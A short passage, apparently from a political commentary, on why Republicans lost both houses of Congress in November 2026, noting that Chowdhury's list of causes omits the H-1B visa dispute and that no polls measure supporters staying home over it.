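Loomer had asked in December 2024 whether Trump's supporters should stay at home in 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Chowdhury lists the usual explanations for the Republican defeat, including the Iran war, petrol prices, inflation, tariffs and Trump's immigration crackdown, but not the H-1B visa. None of the polls or election reports shows how many of Trump's supporters stayed at home because of the visa.
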